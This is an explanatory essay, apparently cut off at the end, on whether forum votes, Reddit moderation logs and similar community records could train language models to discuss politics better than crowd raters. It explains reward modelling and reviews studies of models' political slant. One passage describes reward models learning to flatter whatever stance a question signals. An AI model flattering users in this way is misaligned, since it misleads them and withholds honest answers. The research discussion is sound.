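# Online community norms as training data for AI on contentious political topics

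## How models learn from human raters, and how that works on political topics

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learns in two broad stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of web pages, books and other documents. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions. In post-training, the developer turns the base model into an assistant, first with example conversations and then with people's judgements about which of its answers are better. Those judgements influence how long its answers are, when it declines to help and, on subjects like abortion or gun control, which arguments it mentions and whether it takes a side.

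Researchers call records of such judgements preference data. Much of it comes from crowd raters, whom developers recruit and pay to judge texts, usually through an online work platform or a contractor. Online communities have also judged texts for decades, for their own purposes, and a community record is any stored judgement of this kind. Moderation records log what moderators removed, warned about or approved, and any rule they cited. In a quality nomination, a member or editor deliberately singles out a contribution as good. For example, members of Reddit's debating forum Change My View give a "delta" to a comment that altered their opinion. Bridging ratings come from systems such as Community Notes on X, where users rate notes that add context to posts, and the platform shows the notes that people who usually disagree with each other find helpful. Whether any of these records could improve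 on crowd ratings for teaching a model to discuss politics depends on how training on ratings works, how well it has worked, and what counts as an improvement.

### From one choice to a trained model

Suppose a user asks whether the United States should keep the death penalty, and the model writes answer A, which sets out the case on each side, and answer B, which argues for abolition. A crowd rater reads both and picks A. The developer stores the question, the chosen answer and the rejected one, and repeats this many thousands of times with other questions and other raters.

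No rater can judge everything the model will write later, so the developer trains a second model to predict what raters would choose. This reward model reads a question and an answer and returns a single number, r. A formula for paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects the numbers with the choices. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gives it in a form equivalent to this:

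P(raters choose A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

If the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 2.72 / (2.72 + 1), or about 73 per cent. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, because only the gap between them matters. Training adjusts the reward model to raise the predicted probability of the choices raters made. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of that probability. In this example it is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B, so choices the model predicted were unlikely move the scores more. When 60 raters in 100 prefer A, the gap that fits best is the logarithm of 60/40, about 0.41. When all 100 prefer A, no finite gap is large enough, and training keeps pushing the two scores apart.

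The last step changes the assistant itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely while penalising the model for drifting far from its starting point. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the result that this procedure approximates:

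new probability of an answer = (1/Z) × old probability × exp(β × r)

The constant β controls how strongly the reward changes the probabilities, and Z rescales them so that they add up to one. The result depends on the base model's starting probabilities as well as the raters' judgements. With β = 1 and the scores above, a model that starts with equal chances of giving A and B ends at 73 to 27 in favour of A. A model that starts by favouring B four to one ends at only 40 per cent for A, so it still argues for abolition more often than not.

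Direct preference optimisation (DPO) achieves much the same result without a separate reward model. It adjusts the language model to raise the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measuring each against its probability under the starting model. Christian and colleagues explain that the reward is still implicit, because the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one behaves like a reward score. With both methods, the model learns any consistent pattern in the raters' choices, whether or not the developer wanted it to.

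### What "better" data could mean

One meaning is accuracy, where judgements favour true statements and sound use of evidence over answers that merely please. Another is acceptability to opposing sides, which *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) defines in a way that a survey can measure. The survey would ask people on each side of a dispute whether an answer fairly includes their perspective among others. The best answer is the one with the highest approval among those that all sides approve at the same rate, which Stray calls maximum equal approval. An answer approved by 85 per cent of one side and 25 per cent of the other therefore ranks below one approved by 50 per cent of each.

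Stray, a senior scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, modelled the idea on Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" policy, under which editors look for wording that all major parties to a dispute accept as a fair account of their views. He points out that a model could learn to predict each side's approval much as reward models now predict a rater's choice. He expects little approval from anyone on the most bitter subjects. Partisans tend to see even careful and balanced reporting as hostile to them, and Stray supposes that the best possible answer on whether the war in Gaza is a genocide might satisfy only a fifth of each side. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) have since used the approach in a large-scale human evaluation of AI answers, *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*.

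Judges are representative if their views resemble those of the people who will use the model, and some researchers recruit diverse panels to achieve this. Data is harder to game if a faction, a company or a government would need great effort to shift it unnoticed.

Data that does well by one of these standards may do badly by another. A perfectly representative sample will endorse the public's misconceptions, and two hostile camps may approve an answer that omits a fact awkward for both. Stray's reply is that people who value accuracy would not approve a careless answer. That is probably true of some debates and some debaters, but it is an assumption about them that the measure does not guarantee.

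### What Americans see in the finished models

In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions, on subjects such as school vouchers, transgender rights and birthright citizenship, to 24 models from eight companies (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). Americans then compared the anonymised answers in pairs and said which way the answers leaned. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 10,007 people made 180,126 of these assessments.

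On 18 of the 30 questions, respondents perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a left slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, though Republicans saw more slant overall. Respondents saw about four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's, and on average they could not distinguish Google's or DeepSeek's from neutral. In one answer that respondents placed on the left, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba supported abolishing the death penalty, arguing that human life is always valuable. The answer did not mention victims' families or deterrence.

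Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also tried adding an instruction to take a neutral stance, which requires no retraining. The answers then used words like "complex", "balance" and "sides" more often, and respondents saw less slant in them, rated them higher in quality and expressed more interest in using the model. Polarization Research Lab reports that perceived slant fell most among Republicans. The models could evidently already write balanced answers, but post-training had set a different default, which a sentence or two of instruction changed.

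Hall returned to the subject in *AI's Political Architecture*, with models released by late summer 2025. Respondents again placed every major model except Gemini noticeably to the left, and they placed Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, furthest left. Partisans gave somewhat higher marks to answers slanted their way than their opponents did, but Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest marks to answers without a slant. This fits poorly with the simple theory that models lean left because people reward them for it, since the respondents were politically mixed and compared answers much as crowd raters do. Either the raters who shaped these models differed from these respondents, or they were judging other qualities, or much of the slant came from somewhere else.

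An answer that users perceive as slanted may also be correct. When OpenAI responded to the findings, the three researchers told Fox Business, in *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, that they had set out to measure how users perceive the models' default slant, not to assess companies' motives. According to Harrison, Hall concedes that users may find a factually wrong answer neutral and a correct one biased. The death penalty question is mainly about values, so users can fairly complain if an answer seems one-sided, but other questions have right answers. In February 2024, a user asked Gemini whether Musk's tweets or Hitler had done society more harm, and it replied that this was for each individual to decide. Hall cites the case in *AI's Political Architecture* as the kind of evasion that a single-minded pursuit of neutrality would produce. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*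 (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that true neutrality is neither feasible nor always desirable, though developers can approximate it.

Studies that do not rely on perception also find a lean, but its size depends heavily on the test. For *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) built 2.49 million realistic requests for help with writing, on 212 issues taken from real conversations, and ran a large sample of them on eight models available in late 2024. Each model took a single stance in at least half of its texts on more than 70 per cent of the issues, counting neutrality as a stance, and the eight models' stances were strikingly similar. On a subset of 20 issues, all eight were closer to Democratic than to Republican voters. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) also reports a considerable left lean in eleven commercial and open models, but warns that the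 popular Political Compass questionnaire exaggerates it for some of them and that small changes in wording affect the result.

The political slant measured in a model can depend heavily on the wording of the test. In 2026 the Washington Post reported that GPT-5.5, then the main free ChatGPT model, gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 per cent of its answers, which the Post had limited to 30 words. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, repeated the test and came close to the Post's figure with the limit in place. The share was 62 per cent without the limit and 34 per cent without any of the Post's instructions. It fell to 15.8 per cent once the test also left out questions on which few Republicans hold the supposedly right-wing view, such as whether America should conquer territory for resources. With the same changes, Claude Opus 4.8's share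 fell from 38 per cent to zero. On the remaining questions, 72.6 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers still showed at least a slight preference for the left-leaning side, against 29.5 per cent of Claude's. Language models did most of this scoring, however, and Hall has found that they often disagree with the public about slant.

### How much of the lean comes from raters

The raters' influence should be easiest to see in the reward model, which is trained to imitate their judgments. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write 13,855 pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, matched by topic and as similar as possible in style and length. They then scored every statement with three openly available reward models trained on standard human preference data. All three gave the left-leaning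 statements higher scores on average. The gap was widest for the largest model, although the three also differed in their training data and methods. Results also varied by topic, with left-leaning statements scoring well on climate and energy and right-leaning statements scoring higher on taxes.

The results so far fit the theory that raters reward left-leaning answers, but those from the second half of the study do not. Fulay and colleagues took base models of three sizes and trained new reward models on four collections of true and false statements, covering scientific facts, facts about people and places, common misconceptions and everyday knowledge. They first removed the little political content they found. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the reward model still scored left-leaning statements higher. These models were not trained on raters' choices between answers,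 so raters' political tastes cannot explain the result.

The cause of the pattern is still unresolved. Fulay and colleagues tested whether it came from accidents of style by checking whether a crude model that counts only short word sequences would show it too. That model did on the everyday facts, which language models had written, but not on the other three collections. On a question like climate change, a model that follows the evidence will look partisan in America. But the results don't establish that truth itself leans left, because a language model also wrote the political statements, and its style may have made one side's sentences sound more like the true ones. The base models had also already been trained on a great deal of text about which opinions go with which facts.

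Later work has complicated even the finding about ordinary reward models. Elle tested seven of them, including two of the three that Fulay and colleagues had used. Elle converted each model's scores for the possible answers to opinion-survey questions into a distribution and compared it with the answers of 60 American demographic groups. The models best matched people from the South and people with less formal education, who are not usually thought of as left-leaning, and poorly matched groups with more extreme political ideologies. Part of the conflict may come from how the match was measured. A reward model with fairly even scores will be close to any group whose members spread their answers across the options, and far from any group with firm views, whatever those views are. Fulay and colleagues tested which of two partisan statements scores higher, which is more relevant to training because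 training responds to differences in score.

There is now stronger evidence that much of the lean predates the raters. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training data of three open models and used language models to classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neither. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by ratios from 1.66 to 6.29. The balance of opinion in the data correlated strongly (r = 0.88) with the positions the models took across eight policy areas, and the correlation was already present in most of the base models, before any preference training. The study covered only eight policy areas, and a correlation cannot show that the documents caused the positions, but the timing is evidence against raters being the main source of the lean.

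The researchers could examine post-training data for only one of the three models. In that model's preference dataset, 1.88 per cent of documents leaned left and 0.42 per cent leaned right, a ratio of about 4.5 to one, compared with less than two to one in its pretraining text. Post-training could therefore strengthen an existing lean. However, these figures count political texts, not cases in which a rater chose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer.

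A more direct test holds the raters' choices constant and changes the base model. Christian and colleagues did this with reward models built on the Llama (Meta) and Gemma (Google) families. When scoring answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Llama-based reward model gave its highest scores to variants of "freedom" and a Gemma-based one to variants of "love", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The difference reappeared when Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models with identical data and settings, and it was surprisingly persistent as they added data. They measured broad values rather than party politics, but their results suggest that a developer who replaces crowd raters with a community record will still inherit the base model's leanings.

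Raters probably contribute to chatbots' political lean. Chatbots often lean further left than their base models, and *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) suggests that raters could cause this unintentionally, either because the norms around them influence their judgements or because they choose what they think their employer wants. The paper also says the difference may not be real, since base models often ignore instructions or produce incoherent text, which can hide a lean they already had.

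Raters may also have a bias with no fixed political direction. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a mathematical account in which raters tend to reward answers that agree with the stance a question signals, so a reward model can learn to favor agreement even from data that covers both sides of an issue evenly. If the effect comes from raters favoring answers that match their own views, it should be strongest when the same person writes the question and judges the answers. Balancing left-wing and right-wing raters would not fix this, because the model would learn to flatter both.

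Company policy also shapes a model's political answers, and outsiders can rarely separate its effect from other influences. Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025, during the Trump administration's campaign against what it calls "woke AI", Anthropic described how it trains Claude for "political even-handedness". Such a policy influences the model alongside the raters' choices and may override them. An owner's wishes don't guarantee the outcome either, as public perceptions of Grok suggest. Measuring the raters' influence would require varying their politics while keeping the base model and the company's instructions fixed, and none of these studies does that.

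### How training treats disagreement

Rater-based training has another weakness on political topics, which would remain even if every rater were fair-minded. The Bradley-Terry formula assigns each answer one score, as though all raters shared one scale of quality and departed from it only by chance. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) examined two datasets that had kept each rater's judgement. In one, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers, and they disagreed over which answer was better in 39 per cent of pairs. In the other, three to five raters scored each of about 12,000 pairs, and they disagreed in 24 per cent.

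More than three quarters of the disagreements between raters involved differences of taste or more than one sensible reading of the request, and few were mistakes. The most common cause was how long an answer should be. Some disagreements were closer to politics, such as how to push back on a question that assumes Latinos are privileged.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether reward models' scores reflect such splits. One type of reward model predicts each answer's helpfulness on a five-point scale. Its predictions for the two answers in a pair differed by an average of 1.57 points when no rater had dissented from the majority. They differed by nearly as much, 1.34 points, when some raters strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other. The gaps are similar partly because developers usually reduce each pair to a majority vote, so training treats a three-to-one vote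 the same as a four-to-none vote. But reward models trained on every individual judgement also failed to distinguish the two kinds of pair.

Most of the requests in these datasets were everyday ones, so applying the findings to politics is an inference. It is a small one, because the procedure treats a dispute over immigration the same way as a dispute over bullet points. If 55 per cent of raters favour one side's framing, the majority label marks it as the winner without showing how close the vote was, and reinforcement learning then makes that framing more likely in answers to everyone. Zhang and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a spread of scores for each answer instead of a single score. It was clearly better at telling contested pairs from agreed ones, scoring 0.16 higher on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect result scores 1. The method needs the individual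 judgements, which many published datasets leave out.

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, argue that choosing a single winning answer discards agreement as well as disagreement. Their example is the year of Malaysia's independence, which is 1957 for Malaya and 1963 for the larger federation that took in Sabah and Sarawak. They drew topics from Malaysian online discussions and asked 20 Malaysians whether each of three answers to a question was acceptable. Three people judged each of the 107 questions. On 79 per cent of the questions, at least two answers were each acceptable to a majority. The answer in third position came first on only 14 questions, but most judges found it acceptable on 73.

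Chua and colleagues interpret this as a sign of coexisting cultural frames, each with its own valid answer, but their headline figure does not establish that. Participants accepted 65 per cent of all the answers they saw. If each had accepted answers independently and at random at that rate, about 80 per cent of the questions would have had two or more majority-approved answers, so participants' general readiness to accept answers is enough to produce the figure. Their written reasons are better evidence for distinct frames, though they come from a small group. For political topics, the more useful part of the study may be the way it asked for judgements. People who are asked whether each answer is acceptable can approve an opponent's answer without giving up their own, and a forced choice between two answers does not record that willingness.

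## Upvotes as preference data

Forum votes resemble judgements of acceptability more than forced choices. On Reddit, a discussion site divided into communities called subreddits, a reader can upvote several comments under one post, even ones that contradict each other, and can downvote or ignore the rest. People cast these votes unpaid and in very large numbers. Researchers have used them in training more than any other community record, usually by converting them into forced choices.

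### From two scores to one preference

A Reddit comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, plus the one point every comment starts with. Suppose a member of Change My View argues for abolishing the death penalty, and two replies finish with scores of 120 and 40. A developer can store the original post as the question, the higher-scoring reply as the chosen answer, and the other as the rejected one. A reward model then learns from the pair just as it would from a crowd rater's choice.

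Upvote scores may reflect timing more than merit. If the winning reply appeared in the morning and the losing one in the evening, most readers may have left the thread before seeing both. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data* that early replies on Reddit tend to attract more votes and more answers. They therefore paired only replies posted within an hour of each other. Both replies had to respond to the same comment or post, because a dull remark in a busy thread can outscore a good one in a quiet thread. The winner also had to lead by a set margin and could not have more downvotes than upvotes.

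The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) handles timing differently. It includes a pair only if the later comment has the higher score. In the death penalty example, SHP would leave the pair out because the morning reply's lead could come from its longer exposure. If the evening reply had scored higher, SHP would have kept the pair. This rule removes the advantage of longer exposure, but it also makes the preferred comment the later one in every pair. Someone who replies late has had time to look things up and read the earlier replies, so a reward model could learn to reward signs of lateness instead of quality. The one-hour window largely avoids that problem, but a comment posted fifty minutes earlier still has some advantage.

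### Models trained on votes

Gao and colleagues at Microsoft used their pairs to train DialogRPT, a set of models that rank possible replies in a conversation. The training set had 133 million pairs, mostly from Reddit discussions from 2011 and 2012, but only 40.7 million compared replies by votes. The rest compared replies by the number of answers they drew, or paired real replies with random or machine-written ones. On new pairs, the vote model picked the higher-scoring reply 68 per cent of the time, against 53 per cent for a rule based on length.

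To check its models, the team also had five judges compare each of 1,000 pairs of machine-written replies without seeing any scores. The models that predicted votes and answers, combined, matched the judges' choices only 63 per cent of the time. Adding a model that recognised human-sounding replies raised the figure to 79 per cent. Forum rewards were evidently some guide to individual judges' preferences, but a weak one by themselves.

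Anthropic made more limited use of votes in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). Its researchers added a stage between ordinary pretraining and training on human preferences, in which they trained the reward model on millions of pairs from public websites. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, supplied about 70 per cent of the mixture. Reddit supplied 1.1 million pairs labelled by upvotes, from subreddits the researchers considered high quality. These included Change My View, philosophy and history, but no forum devoted to party politics. Wikipedia supplied pairs in which an editor had reversed suspected vandalism.

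This practice helped the model learn more from small sets of human judgements, even when the later task had little in common with the forums. It worked best when the researchers trained the model to label the better comment in each pair "good" and the other "bad", as separate judgements, rather than to rank one above the other. After 500 pairs of later training, models prepared this way were on average about five percentage points more accurate than models that had learned the ranking directly. The researchers' explanation is that a model often has to unlearn a detailed ranking when the next task ranks things differently, and an experiment with artificial data supported this. The broad features separating a forum's better comments from its worse ones were therefore more useful to them than the forum's order of preference.

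SHP, by contrast, uses votes themselves as preference data. It contains 385,000 pairs from 18 subreddits, and Change My View accounts for about 11 per cent of them. A model trained on the whole set predicts the preferred comment 72 to 73 per cent of the time. Every comment has a score of at least 2, so replies with net downvotes never appear, even as the rejected answer. Stanford also warns in its documentation that the preferred comment is not necessarily the more factual one. A successor, Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, adds Stack Exchange and has between one and ten million examples.

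*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from the team that develops Alibaba's Qwen models, is the largest test of what models learn from votes. The team trained the same base model separately on 800,000 pairs each from Stack Exchange, Quora and Reddit, then tested how well each version predicted which of two chatbot answers people had preferred on Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares models. The Stack Exchange version was right 62.8 per cent of the time, the Quora version 60.2 per cent and the Reddit version 55.1 per cent. An established open reward model scored 60.2 per cent. Good forum data can therefore compete with purpose-made preference data on this test, but the version trained on Reddit did only a little better than guessing.

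Wang and colleagues then trained models on 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange. With more data, the models steadily improved at detecting factual errors and answers that missed the question. The largest also improved at recognising correct answers in mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The models did not show the same improvement on tests of subjective preference. The tests may be part of the reason, since the models gradually gave less weight to length and formatting, which many of the judges still rewarded. The team later used the method in Qwen's training and reported gains of 4 to 8 per cent on internal evaluations.

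Pairs from the mathematics site alone worked about as well on the Chatbot Arena test as pairs from the whole network. Wang and colleagues conclude that human preferences carry over between subjects. But most Stack Exchange content concerns programming or mathematics, where voters can often check whether an answer works. The preference that carried over was probably for careful, relevant answers. That would help with the factual parts of a political question, but it wouldn't settle how much space to give each side.

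### How well a model can learn a community's taste

*VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can learn how Reddit communities differ in what they reward. Its benchmark contains 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits, three each for gaming, science, questions and answers, advice, and politics. The political subreddits are CanadaPolitics, PoliticalDiscussion and socialism. A comment counts as "high" if its score is above the 95th percentile for its subreddit and "low" if it is below the 70th. The benchmark includes up to 2,500 of each kind from every subreddit and omits the comments in between to make the two groups easier to tell apart.

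The main measure of success was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of high comments a model accepts against the share of low ones it wrongly accepts, as its acceptance threshold changes. The area under it equals the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen high comment above a randomly chosen low one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The best results for each method were as follows.

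| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Low toxicity used as a sign of approval | 0.45 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 0.59 |
| DialogRPT, with no further training | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.62 |
| XGBoost, trained on features of the text | 0.67 |
| Logistic regression, trained on the same features | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 0.70 |
| Gemma-3-4B, fine-tuned | 0.71 |
| BERT, trained for each community | 0.71 |
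| ModernBERT, trained on all communities together | 0.73 |
| ModernBERT, trained for each community | 0.74 |

BERT and ModernBERT are encoders, comparatively small language models that classify text instead of writing it. After training on a community's votes, they did better than much larger chatbots working from instructions. GPT-4o reached 0.62 only when its prompt included the comment being replied to and a description of the community. The comparison slightly disadvantages the chatbots because the encoders gave each comment a graded score, while the chatbots only labeled it high or low. Two comments with the same label can't be ranked. Goyal and colleagues also didn't test the strongest models of 2026, so the size of the gap may be out of date.

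Given plain instructions, the chatbots rejected more than 80 per cent of the comments that communities had valued. Goyal and colleagues read 150 of GPT-4o's errors and found that it often treated short or funny comments as low effort and penalised harmless swearing. It also overrated some comments that sounded authoritative but were wrong. They suspect that safety training has taught chatbots to confuse what is desirable with what is sanitised, though they did not test this. Consistent with that suspicion, an automatic detector rated the valued comment as less toxic than a low-scoring one in only 45 per cent of comparisons, so developers cannot identify the comments a community likes just by filtering out rude ones.

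Approval was easiest to predict in the political subreddits. ModernBERT averaged 0.76 on them, compared with 0.72 on gaming and science, and most of the other models also did better on politics. Goyal and colleagues suggest that valued political comments may share consistent traits, such as good reasoning and civility, but their analysis of what drove XGBoost's predictions gives this little support. In political communities, readable prose raised the predicted chance of approval, but supportive and polite language lowered it slightly, as did vocabulary associated with reasoning. Members may instead reward a familiar position, which a model can detect from a few words. A subreddit for socialists would be an obvious place to find this, but the study did not separate a comment's stance from its other qualities. If stance is the explanation, easy prediction is a reason to distrust the votes as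 preference data for a model that should be fair to several sides.

The labels limit what the scores can show, because Goyal and colleagues did not control for timing and ranked comments across a whole subreddit instead of within a thread. A comment may rank high because it appeared early in a popular discussion, and one that nobody saw can land in the low group beside one that readers disliked. The comments date from May 2016 to February 2017, a period that includes an American presidential election, and the political norms they record may have changed since. VASTU also tests only whether models can predict approval, not whether training on that approval would improve a chatbot's political answers.

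### What a vote on a political comment measures

Reddit's etiquette asks users not to downvote an acceptable post just because they dislike it. *Linguistic Characterization of Divisive Topics Online* (2021) notes that only some users comply. The subreddit unpopularopinion also struggles to enforce its own voting rule, which encourages members to upvote opinions that really are unpopular. In *Subreddit R/unpopularopinion* (2019), a member complains that people upvote opinions they share and wrongly think are unpopular. Many users were on versions of Reddit that did not display the reminder of the rule.

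Agreement and loyalty to the group both affect votes. In a survey reported in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (2025), Reddit users were more willing to upvote a view the more strongly they agreed with it. They also rated themselves less likely to upvote views that went against the community's opinion (4.93 on average) than views that matched it (5.63). Upvotes are anonymous, so fear of being seen cannot easily explain the difference. Downvotes can discourage the minority from speaking at all. *Understanding Online Discussion Across Difference* (2024), a study of arguments about guns on Reddit, proposes hiding or removing downvotes to make discussion between opponents less intimidating.

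Votes also reflect the quality and style of comments. Gao and colleagues cite earlier research in which better posts generally received more votes, although posts of similar quality could end with very different totals. Goyal and colleagues cite Papakyriakopoulos, Engelmann and Winecoff (2023) as showing that upvotes in political subreddits signal which styles of rhetoric a community approves. GPT-4o's failure to recognize the appeal of popular jokes suggests that voters reward wit too.

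One way to separate these influences is to change a single trait and hold the rest constant. In *VALUESCOPE*, Park, Li and colleagues (2024) trained models for 13 subreddits, some of them political, to predict a comment's votes from its text, the post's title and the time. They then had a language model change a trait such as sarcasm or politeness while keeping the comment's content, and compared the predictions for the two versions. Because the post and time stay the same, the difference estimates what the community thinks of that trait, though no member voted on the rewritten comments. The traits they chose concern style, so their results cannot show how much a community rewards agreement with its politics.

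A net score also hides disagreement. A comment with 510 upvotes and 500 downvotes has the same net score as one with ten upvotes and no downvotes. *Something's Brewing! Early Prediction of Controversy-causing Posts from Discussion Features* (2019) treats posts with many votes of both kinds as the most controversial. It measures this with Reddit's estimate of the percentage of votes that are upvotes, because Reddit does not reveal true vote counts. SHP records this percentage for each post but only the net score for each comment. A model trained on its pairs therefore cannot learn whether nearly everyone liked the winning reply or only one large faction did, much as a majority label from crowd raters hides a close vote.

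### How early votes influence later ones

Crowd raters usually judge an answer without knowing what others thought of it, but forum voters can often see the current score. To test whether seeing the score affects votes, Muchnik, Taylor and Aral (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, ran a five-month randomised experiment on a news site similar to Reddit. From the 101,281 comments in the study, they chose some at random and raised or lowered their initial ratings. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that random assignment was essential because a comment with a high score may simply be good and would attract more upvotes anyway.

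The next person to see a comment with an artificially raised rating was 32 per cent more likely to rate it favourably than if the researchers had left the rating alone. The advantage accumulated, and these comments finished with ratings 25 per cent higher on average. Lowered ratings had no lasting effect on average, because other people's corrective votes offset the extra negative votes they attracted. Raised ratings drew in more voters and, Taylor reports, also changed how people voted. The effect also depended on whether voters were looking at the opinions of friends or enemies.

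MIT News (2013) reports that positive herding occurred in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those about economics, IT, general news or fun. Political discussions are thus among those where a chance early upvote is most likely to grow into an apparent preference. Suppose two equally good comments would each have finished with 20 points, but one receives a chance early upvote. With the average increase of 25%, it finishes with 25 points, and a dataset that treats any difference in score as a preference records it as the better comment. Controlling for when the comments were posted does not help, since a later comment can also receive a chance early upvote.

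Requiring a larger score gap would exclude many such cases. Stanford's documentation suggests training on pairs in which one score is at least double the other, and reports that stricter selection like this improved accuracy on most test pairs from a cooking forum. But Wang and colleagues found that pairs separated by one or two votes trained a model about as well as pairs separated by eleven or more. Their pairs came mainly from programming and mathematics, and the herding experiment found no effect in discussions of IT. The stricter rule looks safer for political comments, but it removes only small accidental leads, and a large gap can still come from a faction that votes together.

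### Asking about agreement separately

Some forums have changed how voting works. The LessWrong post *Thoughts on voting as approve/disapprove and agree/disagree* argued that many people upvote only comments they agree with, which gives an advantage to arguments for what readers already believe. It proposed separate votes on whether readers approve of a comment and whether they agree with it. LessWrong adopted a system of this kind, and the Effective Altruism Forum followed. Only the vote on a comment's overall value affects its author's karma, or reputation score. Readers can therefore reward a good argument while openly disagreeing with its conclusion.

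The two votes still tend to correlate. *Unsurprisingly there is a strong relationship between overall karma and agreement*, a contribution to the Effective Altruism Forum, offers two explanations. Readers may overrate comments they agree with, even when they can vote on agreement separately. Or true comments may tend to be both more useful and more widely believed, in which case the correlation is not evidence of bias.

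The difference between these explanations matters for training. A developer could estimate how much approval a comment would normally receive given its level of agreement, and reward only the excess. A comment that many readers disagreed with but still rated highly would then do well, and a popular slogan would not. This adjustment removes bias if bias explains the link between agreement and approval, but if the link comes from truth, it penalises comments for being right. The Reddit and Stack Exchange datasets do not allow the adjustment, because their voters had only one scale for both agreement and approval.

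Separate scores for approval and agreement also don't show who voted. On a forum where most members share a political outlook, a comment can earn high approval and low agreement because members admired an unusual argument from their own side. A developer would need to know something about each voter's views to tell whether opponents found the comment fair.

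## Moderation records as training data

Moderators decide whether a comment may stay on a forum. They should apply the community's rules whatever they think of the comment's politics, so in principle their decisions, unlike most upvotes, depend on how someone argues rather than which side they take. How well this works in practice depends on which decisions a developer uses and what the model learns from them.

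### What a moderation log holds

Reddit logs every action by a subreddit's moderators. *On Positive Moderation Decisions* (Samory, 2021) lists the main contents of an entry as the action, the moderator responsible, the user or text concerned, and the reason. An entry might show that a moderator removed a comment under Rule 2, "Be civil". If the user appealed successfully, a later entry would show that the comment was approved. Only a subreddit's own moderators can read its log, and only for the past 90 days. But some subreddits have invited a bot that makes their logs public, and Samory collected more than four million actions from over 400 of them.

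These logs contain fewer usable judgements than their size suggests. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examined 4.3 million approvals and removals in 24 subreddits, most of them political or controversial. The actions concerned 3.7 million comments, but only 594,000 (16 per cent) came with an interpretable reason. Bots took 44 per cent of the actions. Almost 40 per cent of the comments were in the log because moderators had put a whole thread under review, which is little evidence about any one comment.

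### Three ways to train on moderators' decisions

The simplest use of these records is to train a classifier on removed comments and comments that stayed up. The classifier estimates the chance that moderators would remove a new text. Developers can use this estimate to block an assistant's worst answers or as a penalty in reinforcement learning.

A developer can also pair a removed reply with a surviving reply to the same post, and train a reward model to prefer the surviving one. Or the developer can use the community's rules instead of individual decisions, and turn them into written principles such as "criticise the argument and leave the person alone". In Anthropic's constitutional AI method, a language model criticises and revises answers according to principles like these, and the results become training data.

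Pairs of removed and retained replies are especially interesting for political topics because a model can learn conduct from them without learning to take a side. In an invented example, a post argues for raising the minimum wage, and two replies oppose it. Moderators remove one for incivility: "Spoken like someone who has never run anything. Clowns like you are why small shops close." They leave up the other: "I doubt this would help the people you have in mind. A café with thin margins would cut hours, and the newest staff would lose theirs first."

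Imagine that the reward model's score is the sum of a part for the position, s, and a part for conduct, c. The gap between the two replies is then:

r(survivor) − r(removed) = (s + c₁) − (s + c₂) = c₁ − c₂

The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on this gap. Since both replies oppose the increase, s cancels, and the model can fit the pair only by changing how it scores conduct. If the surviving reply had supported the increase, the model could have fitted the pair just as well by learning to favour higher minimum wages. A few such pairs would do little harm, but thousands could teach a political lean if moderators removed one side's comments more often.

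Real reward models do not divide their scores so neatly. In the example, the reply that moderators kept is more polite and also gives a reason, so the model would learn to value reasons too, which is desirable here. If moderators held one side to a stricter standard of politeness, the model would still learn that bias. Even so, comparing only replies that take the same position removes the most obvious way a forum's politics could enter the reward. The datasets of removed comments described below do not pair replies this way, so a developer would first have to label each reply's position, perhaps with a language model.

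### What the first classifiers learned

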